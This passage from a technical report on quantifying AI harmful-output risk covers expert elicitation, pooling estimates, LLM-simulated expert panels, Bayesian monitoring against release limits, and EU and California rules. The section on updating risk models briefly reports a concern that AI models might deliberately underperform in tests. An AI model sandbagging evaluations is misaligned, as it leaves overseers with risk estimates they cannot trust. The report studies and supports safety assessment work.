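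The protocol also doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode (the most probable value). This can matter a great deal for rare outputs. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about the rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the 90% range extends a factor of 10 either side of the median. The mean is then 2.7 times the median and 19 times the mode. The probability of a harmful output in the next conversation equals the mean, so a best guess of 1 in 10,000 implies a probability of about 1 in 3,800 if the guess was the median and about 1 in 530 if it was the mode.

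Experts can also anchor on background information, so Hemming and colleagues suggest providing it only after the first round. A developer could hold back the previous version's measured rate until the experts have written down their estimates, since an expert who sees that rate first may repeat it.

### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) explain in *Scalable Delphi*, experts in a Delphi study independently give estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. These steps repeat until the estimates converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took years.

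Unlike either of these procedures, Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on seed questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each question, the expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as much as this expert did. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, and can give zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

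Here is an invented test with ten seed questions.

| True answers falling | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The second expert's ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. The first expert gets over 400 times as much weight, before any adjustment for the width of the ranges.

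A developer could use unpublished rates from earlier model versions as seed questions. Someone who forecasts common behaviours well may still do badly on very rare ones, so the seed questions should cover both. Weighting experts by their performance may also make little difference. In a study where 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted one, according to Lorenz and Fritz. But there is still good reason to test experts. Hemming and colleagues cite conservation research that found nobody could tell in advance which experts would be reliable, while a forecasting tournament showed that past performance on similar questions could identify the most valuable ones.

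### Pooling three experts

Suppose three experts put the probability that a conversation will contain a harmful output at 100, 10 and 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three, or 37 in 100,000. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, or 10 in 100,000. For a million conversations, the developer would expect 370 harmful ones by the first method and 100 by the second.

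| Experts' figures, per 100,000 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10 and 1 | 37 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 100, 10 and 0.01 | 37 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 1,000, 10 and 1 | 337 | 22 | 16 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest figure. In the second row, the most optimistic expert's figure is a hundred times lower, but the arithmetic mean barely changes. The geometric mean gives each expert's order of magnitude equal influence, but it falls to zero if any expert answers zero.

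If the analyst thinks one of the three experts is right but can't tell which, the arithmetic mean gives the correct probability for the next conversation, because it averages the three possible chances. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three estimates are imperfect readings of the same quantity, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A developer who reports only a pooled figure should therefore say how they calculated it. Publishing the three original estimates would be better still, since a reader can't recover them from the mean.

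### Estimating attack success from test scores

The few AI studies with published expert estimates mostly concern cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance of success without a model at 25%. The experts considered five scenarios, each with a different task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, as the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team had taken between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve each of these tasks.

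The experts followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered throughout, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misread the question. The remaining experts estimated a 30 to 35% chance of success with the leading models of the time, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

That last range was wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought that such challenges are too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems.

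For the fourth of the five tasks, Group A's estimates ranged from 40 to 60% before discussion and from 55 to 60% afterwards. Group B's two remaining members began at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Someone who saw only one group's final answers would have thought that experts broadly agreed. With three people in one group and two in the other, this is weak evidence about the effects of group discussion, but it is a reason to run more than one group.

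Some of the disagreement came from how the question was asked. Experts asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had. It was also unclear whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task.

### From one step to a whole risk model

In December 2025, several of the same researchers published a six-step procedure for estimating the total annual damage from such attacks (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into measurable parameters, estimates those parameters for attackers without AI, picks test scores that indicate a model's abilities, asks experts how each parameter would change at different scores, and combines the answers by simulation.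 The parameters cover the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

Human experts give their estimates using the IDEA protocol. A risk model may contain tens of parameters, most of which need estimates at about five levels of ability, so one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore also tried a simulated panel, in which a language model answered as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. When they gave it results from two test sets that measure similar skills, its estimates of the help attackers would get differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The panel was consistent, but it could still be wrong by the same amount each time.

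The researchers also tested a human reviewer. They falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent him all 12. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging evidence for expert review, but the test involved one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

In the final simulation, the computer picks an expert at random and uses that expert's answers for every parameter. This keeps a pessimist's answers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the resulting distribution pools their views as an arithmetic mean would. Murray and colleagues warn that the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about average values, not variation between attacks. The method therefore probably understates total damage when a few extreme attacks cause most of it.

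### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole Delphi panel, including the mediator, with language models. They had no true attack probabilities to compare with the estimates, so they first tested the panels on a related task with known answers. They gave each panel the success rates of various AI agents on a set of security tasks, then had it estimate the success rate of another agent whose result they had hidden. They did this for three sets of tasks, using a single round with five simulated experts.

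| | Cybench | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 panel | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 panel | 4.5 points | 5.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Average error when predicting the mean of the other agents | 20.0 points | 12.3 points | 16.7 points |

Panels using Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym turned negative. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, so the panels seem to rely on what they know about each agent's capabilities.

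The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Discussion made them look more certain but left the larger differences, which were between models, mostly unresolved. On questions about ransomware, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before the mediator's summary and 0.5 afterwards. The same expert profile run on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Analysts who use such panels should therefore compare several models and look at the first-round answers.

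Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench workshop. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by 5.0. The panel's estimates therefore resemble those of one human group, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

It is easy to rerun a language-model panel when new evidence arrives. After Lorenz and Fritz added newer ice-sheet measurements to the briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. But these are still new, directly assigned estimates, and the size of the change might have been different with another model.

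### What carries over to harmful outputs

Most of these studies concern harm that occurs after a model produces a harmful output. In the Cybench workshop, the experts had to assume that the criminals could already use the model's full abilities, through a jailbreak or a stolen copy. They didn't estimate the probability of getting past the safeguards, which was a separate factor in the calculation. A result of 35% therefore doesn't measure the jailbreak rate, although an estimate of that rate could supply the missing factor.

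The accuracy figures don't apply to rare outputs either. An average error of 5 percentage points is good when success rates vary widely between agents, but it is too large to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. A panel estimating rare outputs would need to be tested on the ratio of its estimates to the observed rates, as OpenAI did for its deployment simulation.

One of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware questions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Stating the condition clearly removed most of the difference between their answers and the human ones. A question about harmful outputs could cause similar confusion if some experts consider all conversations and others consider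 only attacks.

### How accurate experts are

No published study appears to compare experts' forecasts of a jailbreak or harmful-output rate with a later measurement. Jones and colleagues forecast from a fitted line, and OpenAI forecast from replayed conversations. It is therefore unknown whether experts' forecasts would be more accurate than the previous version's rate, which was typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

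Hemming and colleagues list overconfidence, anchoring and groupthink among the common faults of expert judgement. If an expert is 70% sure of each of ten ranges, about seven should contain the truth, but experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. The four-question format was designed partly to address this. It reduces overconfidence, but the ranges still need to be checked.

Forecasts are hard to check when each one concerns a single rare event. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to each of 1,000 unrelated events, and the true probability is 1 in 1,000. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the expert will then look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Forecasts of a harmful-output rate are much easier to test, because each one covers thousands or millions of conversations. A developer who asked experts about 20 categories before every release would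 soon know how large the experts' errors were.

For some AI questions, experts can disagree widely and there is no outcome to check their estimates against. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A group of sceptics put it at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. At least one group must be badly wrong, but neither can learn this from experience in time to correct its estimate.

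The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This suggests that an expert's experience with last year's models can quickly go out of date. It doesn't show that experts would also underestimate harmful outputs, because a more capable model may give more dangerous help when its safeguards fail but may also be better at recognising a harmful request.

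### Asking about the parts or the whole

An analyst can ask experts for the harmful-output rate directly, or ask about its parts, such as the share of conversations that are attacks, and calculate the rate from their answers.

Murray and colleagues break risks into parts and describe both the benefits and the drawbacks of doing so. Narrower questions are easier to answer and to connect to test results, and experts' answers to them show which part contributes most to the risk. But the analyst will inevitably leave out some routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different mechanisms when they answer questions about different parts, so that the combined figure doesn't describe any possible situation.

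Errors can also build up when estimates are multiplied. If a calculation multiplies five estimates that are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 5. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32.

Multiplying separate estimates can also give the wrong answer when the quantities rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that a working jailbreak becomes public. If it does, attacks will make up 1% of conversations and 20% will succeed. If it doesn't, they will make up 0.1% and 1% will succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is about 100 per 100,000 conversations, but an analyst who asks for the average share of attacks (0.55%) and the average success rate (10.5%) separately, then multiplies them, will get 58. An expert who answers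 the overall question may allow for the connection without having to describe it. The methodology has this weakness because it doesn't model the tendency for more attackers to try when success is more likely. It also omits the standard term for routes to harm outside the model, which in effect treats them as impossible.

The case for asking experts directly for the overall probability is strongest when they agree about every part but still disagree about the total. They must then disagree about how the parts fit together, and multiplying the agreed figures would hide that disagreement. Defenders of narrower questions can reply that people who answer a broad question may disagree partly because they have different scenarios in mind.

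Breaking the question into parts is more useful for harmful outputs than for annual cyber damage. A developer can measure the success rate of known attacks in tests, and needs experts mainly to estimate the share of attacks in traffic and to assess attacks that nobody has seen yet. After release, the developer can also check the calculated total against a sample of traffic. It still makes sense to ask some experts for the total before they see the parts. If they say 100 per 100,000 and the calculation gives 10 per 100,000, either the experts are overestimating or the calculation has left something out, and the developer should find out which before relying on either figure.

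### Intervals, belief and plausibility

Some researchers think the problem is asking for a single probability at all. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. At least one face has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. Someone who judges by the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the hidden faces, and the single probability doesn't show that ignorance.

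Lohn proposes that an expert divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who assigns 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gets a probability of 0.25, and so does one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But the second expert is reporting that they know almost nothing, and a regulator would want to know that.

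Difficulties arise when an analyst combines the judgements of several experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule used to handle conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflicting part as ignorance.

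| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The choice of rule can matter even more for rare outputs. If two experts each give a probability of 1 in 10,000 and claim no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines them into about 1 in 100 million, because it starts from even odds and treats each figure as separate evidence against harm. This is absurd if both experts were reading the same test results. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence, which would leave the figure at 1 in 10,000. He admits that the rules can give strange results and that no technique is always best. He values these measures more for describing and communicating risk than for their accuracy.

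Lohn's proposal is most useful when there are no counts, as with a kind of attack that nobody has tried and for which an expert may have little evidence either way. He accepts that probability often works for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for people to collect statistics. Harmful outputs in ordinary use can also be counted, and a chance model can already represent ignorance about their rate with a wide prior.

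Flage and colleagues consider a simpler alternative, in which the expert gives a lower and an upper probability. They are sympathetic to this approach because risk assessors usually report to someone else, who can't see how much judgement went into an exact figure. An interval can also record what experts agree on. If experts disputed only the share of attacks in the earlier example, they could still agree that attacks add between 0.2 and 20 harmful conversations per 100,000.

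But an expert who finds it hard to justify one number now has to justify two. The numbers are also harder to interpret. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to a bet or to a draw from an urn. An interval of 0.2 to 0.5 means that the expert finds the event more likely than drawing one particular ball out of five and less likely than drawing one out of two, but won't be more precise. Flage and colleagues report that assessors need a lot of training to think this way and often ask what they gain from it.

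This objection applies more strongly to measures such as Belief. Cooke, whose method weights experts by their test results, has asked for an operational definition of "possibility", a related measure. Such a definition would state what someone would have to do or observe to assign it a value. Under one proposed interpretation, a Belief of 0.8 is as strong as the word of a witness who has an 80% chance of being reliable, but Flage and colleagues still find phrases like "degree of belief" too unclear in this theory. A developer would also struggle to test a Belief value against a month of traffic, because traffic shows the rate of harmful outputs rather than the strength of evidence.

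Flage and colleagues recommend that, until better methods exist, analysts keep using exact probabilities and describe the knowledge behind them, adding an interval where the information naturally takes that form. For example, an expert who puts the rate at 1 in 10,000 could state that the figure assumes no jailbreak is circulating publicly, and give a second figure for a month when one is.

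## Matching the method to the purpose of the analysis

Stating the knowledge behind a probability helps a developer judge it, but the probability must also be relevant to the question at hand. Releasing a model, monitoring it, replacing it and guarding against a catastrophe each require estimating a different quantity.

| Decision | Quantity needed | Data available | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
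| A single release decision | Probability that harm in a stated period exceeds a limit | Tests, simulations, earlier versions | Direct assignment |
| Weekly monitoring | Probability that the current chance exceeds a limit | A new count every week | Chance model |
| A new version | Range for the new version's chance | The old version's counts, tests of the new one | Chance model with a discounted prior |
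| A catastrophe nobody has observed | Probability of at least one in a stated period | Near misses and tests of single steps | Direct assignment, scenario by scenario |

### Deciding once whether to release a model

Suppose a developer wants no more than 1 in 20,000 conversations to contain a harmful output, and will decide only once, before release. The developer can ask an expert for the probability that more than 50 of the first million conversations will contain a harmful output. If the method should match the purpose of the analysis, it is enough for the expert to assign this probability directly, because it concerns one well-chosen event and nobody plans to revise it.

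A best guess of the rate would not be enough, because it doesn't show how likely the rate is to exceed the limit. In the invented example, an expert whose beliefs match the Beta(2, 19,998) prior would put that probability at about 3 in 4, which is a good reason to delay the release.

PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* describes a direct method for such go/no-go decisions. Assessors write scenarios, choose a severity and likelihood level for each, and fill in a report card that shows the highest risk level in each group. If fifty independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 5%, but the card would show the same risk level as for a single scenario. Assessors therefore need to read the card alongside the full list of scenarios, as the framework instructs.

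A direct assignment can also mislead if the release turns out to involve several decisions. A developer who starts with a few users and widens access step by step can learn from the count of harmful outputs at each step, and so should ask experts for a distribution over the rate of harmful outputs before the first step.

### Monitoring a model against a limit

Suppose the developer releases the model anyway, keeps the limit of 1 in 20,000 and samples 100,000 conversations a week. If 3 of the first week's sampled conversations are harmful, the posterior is Beta(5, 119,995). The probability that the chance exceeds the limit is the area of this distribution above 0.00005, which a spreadsheet's beta function can calculate.

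For rare outputs, there is also a shortcut. The area is almost exactly the probability that a Poisson count with a mean of 120,000 × 0.00005 = 6 is 4 or lower, where 4 is one less than the first beta parameter. This gives

*e*^−6 × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36 + 54) = 0.285,

or about 29%, down from 74% before the data.

Whether 29% is low enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If withdrawing an acceptable model causes a loss of *W* and keeping an unacceptable one causes a loss of *K*, withdrawal has the lower expected loss once the probability that the model is unacceptable exceeds *W*/(*W* + *K*). If the losses are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If keeping an unacceptable model is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%, and the developer should withdraw the model after week one.

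The developer can work out what a second week would change before grading any of it.

| Harmful conversations in week two's 100,000 | Probability that the chance exceeds 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 13 | 97% |

Under the 50% rule, the developer would withdraw the model after 7 or more harmful conversations in the second week, which has an 18% probability under the posterior from week one. The developer should also check how often the rule would lead to the wrong decision. If the true chance were 4 per 100,000, below the limit of 5, the developer would needlessly withdraw the model 11% of the time. If it were 8 per 100,000, the model would stay in use 31% of the time.

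The 29% also depends heavily on the prior weight. With the same prior mean, it would be 14% at a weight of 2,000 conversations and above 99.9% at a weight of 2 million. If clustering gave the week-one sample a design effect of 5, as in the earlier example of repeated jailbreaks, the probability would rise to 58% and the 50% rule would require withdrawal.

A constant-chance model can also react too slowly. In the earlier series of 3, 4, 3 and 14 harmful conversations, it gives an 84% probability after week four that the chance exceeds the limit. An analyst who restarts from the original prior in week four gets more than 99.9%. A developer who withdraws models when this probability reaches 90% would therefore wait at least another week if they relied on the constant-chance model.

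### A new version with no record of its own

Judging by OpenAI's published rates, the prior for a new model version should give the old version's record only as much weight as about two observed harmful outputs.

Suppose the old version produced 60 harmful conversations in a sample of 2 million, or 3 per 100,000, and the new version produces 9 in its first 100,000. If the analyst adds these counts to the full old record, the probability that the new version's chance of producing a harmful conversation exceeds 5 per 100,000 is below 1 in 1,000. If the analyst first scales the old record down to two harmful conversations in about 67,000, which keeps the same rate, the probability is 78%. Under the 50% rule, the model would stay in use based on the first calculation but be withdrawn based on the second.

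The old record doesn't help with harms that come from a new ability, so the analyst needs tests of that ability and an expert's estimate of how people will use it. For familiar harms, the analyst can use a simulation to adjust the prior mean.

### A catastrophic output that nobody has observed

For the rarest events, a record with no harmful outputs provides very little evidence. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the chance of a catastrophic output in a conversation is equally likely to be either 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million.

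| Conversations without the event | Probability of that record if the chance is 1 in 10 million | Probability of the higher chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% | 49.8% |
| 1 million | 90% | 48% |
| 10 million | 37% | 29% |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 0.01% |

After a million clean conversations, the analyst has learned almost nothing about which chance is right. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the higher of the two chances. Lowering the limit to that chance, 1 in 10 million, would take about 30 million clean conversations. A popular model could reach that number soon after release, but the release decision has to be made before then. The count is also useful only if a grader would have recognised the event.

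Aviation has the same difficulty. Murray and colleagues report that the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Software engineers who assess safety-critical systems have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to interpret records that show no failures. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analyst finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive these worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

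Suppose an assessor says only that they are 90% sure the chance of a harmful output is at most 1 in 10 million. One prior that fits this statement puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10 million and 10% just above it. Clean conversations, meaning those without a harmful output, are almost equally probable under both values, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however many there are. To learn from the clean record even in the worst case, the assessor would have to state something more, such as a probability that the chance is far below the limit.

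Using scenarios to assign a probability directly is usually more informative. The developer can ask experts how likely it is that the model has the dangerous ability, that someone gets past the safeguards and misuses it, and that serious harm follows. If the answers for one year are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, each assuming the earlier events happen, the probability of this scenario is 1 in 10,000. Tests may provide evidence about the ability and the safeguards, even though nobody has observed the catastrophe.

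This total covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, so it may be too low. It can also be wrong when attackers learn from failed attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector that blocks an attacker's first 100 attempts. The attacker uses those failures to design the next attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the probability of an eventual breach.

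Touzet and colleagues argue that for some harms, no estimated probability is good enough and developers should have to prove that the harm can't occur. They reviewed five industries and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. But Touzet and colleagues concede that developers can't yet prove this about current AI models. Until they can, a developer has to rely on uncertain probabilities, restrict access or not release the model.

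### Turning an expert's range into a prior

When monitoring a model or assessing a new version, the developer can combine the two approaches by using expert judgement as the prior. The expert needs to give a range as well as a best guess. The expert in the earlier elicitation example expected 100 harmful conversations in a million and was 80% sure the count was between 10 and 500. The analyst can represent this range with a beta distribution that has 10% of its probability below 10 per million and 10% above 500 per million.

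The resulting prior has a first parameter of about 0.7 and a weight of about 3,600 conversations. Its median is about 118 per million, close to the expert's best guess, so the three answers are reasonably consistent. Its mean is about 200 per million because of the long upper tail. The analyst should show the expert both figures, because this prior would not match the beliefs of someone who meant 100 per million as a mean.

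The fit also adds beliefs the expert never stated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out that it is hard to elicit a prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing else. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale also fits the expert's range, but it puts the 99th percentile at about 2,500 per million, compared with about 1,100 for the beta distribution. If the decision depends on such high rates, the analyst should ask the expert about them directly or report results for both priors.

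### When the data conflict with the prior

The earlier check of a prior against the data also works for high counts. Under Beta(2, 19,998), the probability of 31 or more harmful conversations in the first 100,000 is about 2%. After such a count, Bayes' rule would still average the prior and the data into a posterior, but the posterior would not show whether the expert, the traffic or the grader was the problem.

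The developer can therefore decide in advance which observations will lead to a fresh judgement instead of a routine update. After week one of the invented example, the probability of 13 or more harmful conversations in week two is just under 1%, so the developer might choose that as the trigger. A 1% trigger checked every week would give at least one false alarm in about 40% of years, even if the chance model were correct. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only means someone has to read a few dozen conversations.

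Other triggers don't involve counts. A jailbreak may become public, the developer may give the model a new tool, or several harmful outputs may turn out to have the same cause. Murray and colleagues describe a slower check for estimates of annual damage. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but the yearly figures show no effect, the analysts should review the risk model.

Choosing triggers in advance makes it harder for a developer to call for a rethink only when the posterior is unwelcome. The experts must also say which data they have seen. If their new prior already reflects week two's 13 harmful conversations, updating it on those conversations would count the same evidence twice.

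### What risk modellers say about updating

Touzet and colleagues support this combination of methods in their review. They recommend using experts' probabilities as priors and revising them with evaluations, incidents and the results of deliberate attacks. They argue that analysts should revise risk models continuously because AI abilities and threats change quickly, and suggest tracking indicators with thresholds set in advance. They also warn that the estimates could become less reliable if models start deliberately underperforming in tests. They base their recommendation on the properties of Bayesian methods and on practice in other industries, and don't test whether updated AI risk models predict harm better than fresh expert estimates.

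*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two ways of modelling misuse. The scenario-based method is the six-step procedure of Murray and colleagues. Experts have already linked test scores to the probability of each step of an attack, so analysts can use a new score to update the estimate. But they can't use the score to check whether the experts' link was right, which requires data on actual attacks.

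The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Its purpose is to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit that calls for action, such as a pause in deployment. When analysts get evidence about one variable, they can update the probabilities of the others.

In the earlier example, there was an even chance that a jailbreak would become public, which would raise the rate of successful attacks from 1 to 200 per 100,000 conversations. Suppose the developer then samples 1,000 conversations and finds no successful attacks. That result has a 13.5% probability if the jailbreak is public and a 99% probability if it isn't. The probability that it is public therefore falls from 50% to 12%, and the expected rate falls from about 100 to 25 per 100,000.

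Bayesian networks become difficult to fill in as they grow. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 conditional probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Scenario models are easier to build, but Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified.

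The paper doesn't choose between the two methods, and its authors include developers of both. It argues that the quality of a risk model depends on its intended use. Enforcing a limit may require cautious, upper-end estimates, while a rough estimate may be enough to rank safeguards. Many existing methods cover only some scenarios, so their estimates are closer to lower bounds and are risky to use for enforcing limits. This argument supports matching the method to the decision, but it is based on expert discussion, not a comparison of forecasts.

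The workshop identified validation as one of the least developed areas. Nobody can check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened. Participants suggested testing how sensitive the results are to each input and checking individual parts of a model against experiments, for example on how much an AI model helps novice hackers. The 29% in the monitoring example is sensitive to the prior weight, and a different weight can lower it to 14% or raise it to almost 100%.

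The participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models. Most thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption, and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that analysts can see which assumptions new information may have overturned.

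### What regulators ask for

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate". The requirement covers large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so signatories don't have to estimate a rate for every kind of harmful output.

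The Code requires developers to revise their assessments. Before release, they must list foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They must update their report to the European AI Office if one of these conditions occurs, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Lohn's brief, also says that findings from monitoring after release should inform the risk analysis and the estimates based on it.

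A developer could meet the duty without Bayes' rule by asking experts for a new label every six months, although an auditor couldn't recalculate the label. A developer with a chance model could include a count among the conditions, such as 7 harmful conversations in the next 100,000. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer who has compared earlier forecasts with later rates could use the typical error to set that margin.

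Jackson and colleagues say that California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk but, like the European rules, largely leaves the methods undefined. By default, SB 53 also requires a summary of risks from internal use every three months, which implies repeated assessment, but it doesn't specify how one quarter's estimate should depend on the last. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers produce the estimates, independent experts audit them and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. For a limit on harmful outputs, the regulator would also have to specify the unit, the period and how probable a breach must be before the developer has to act.
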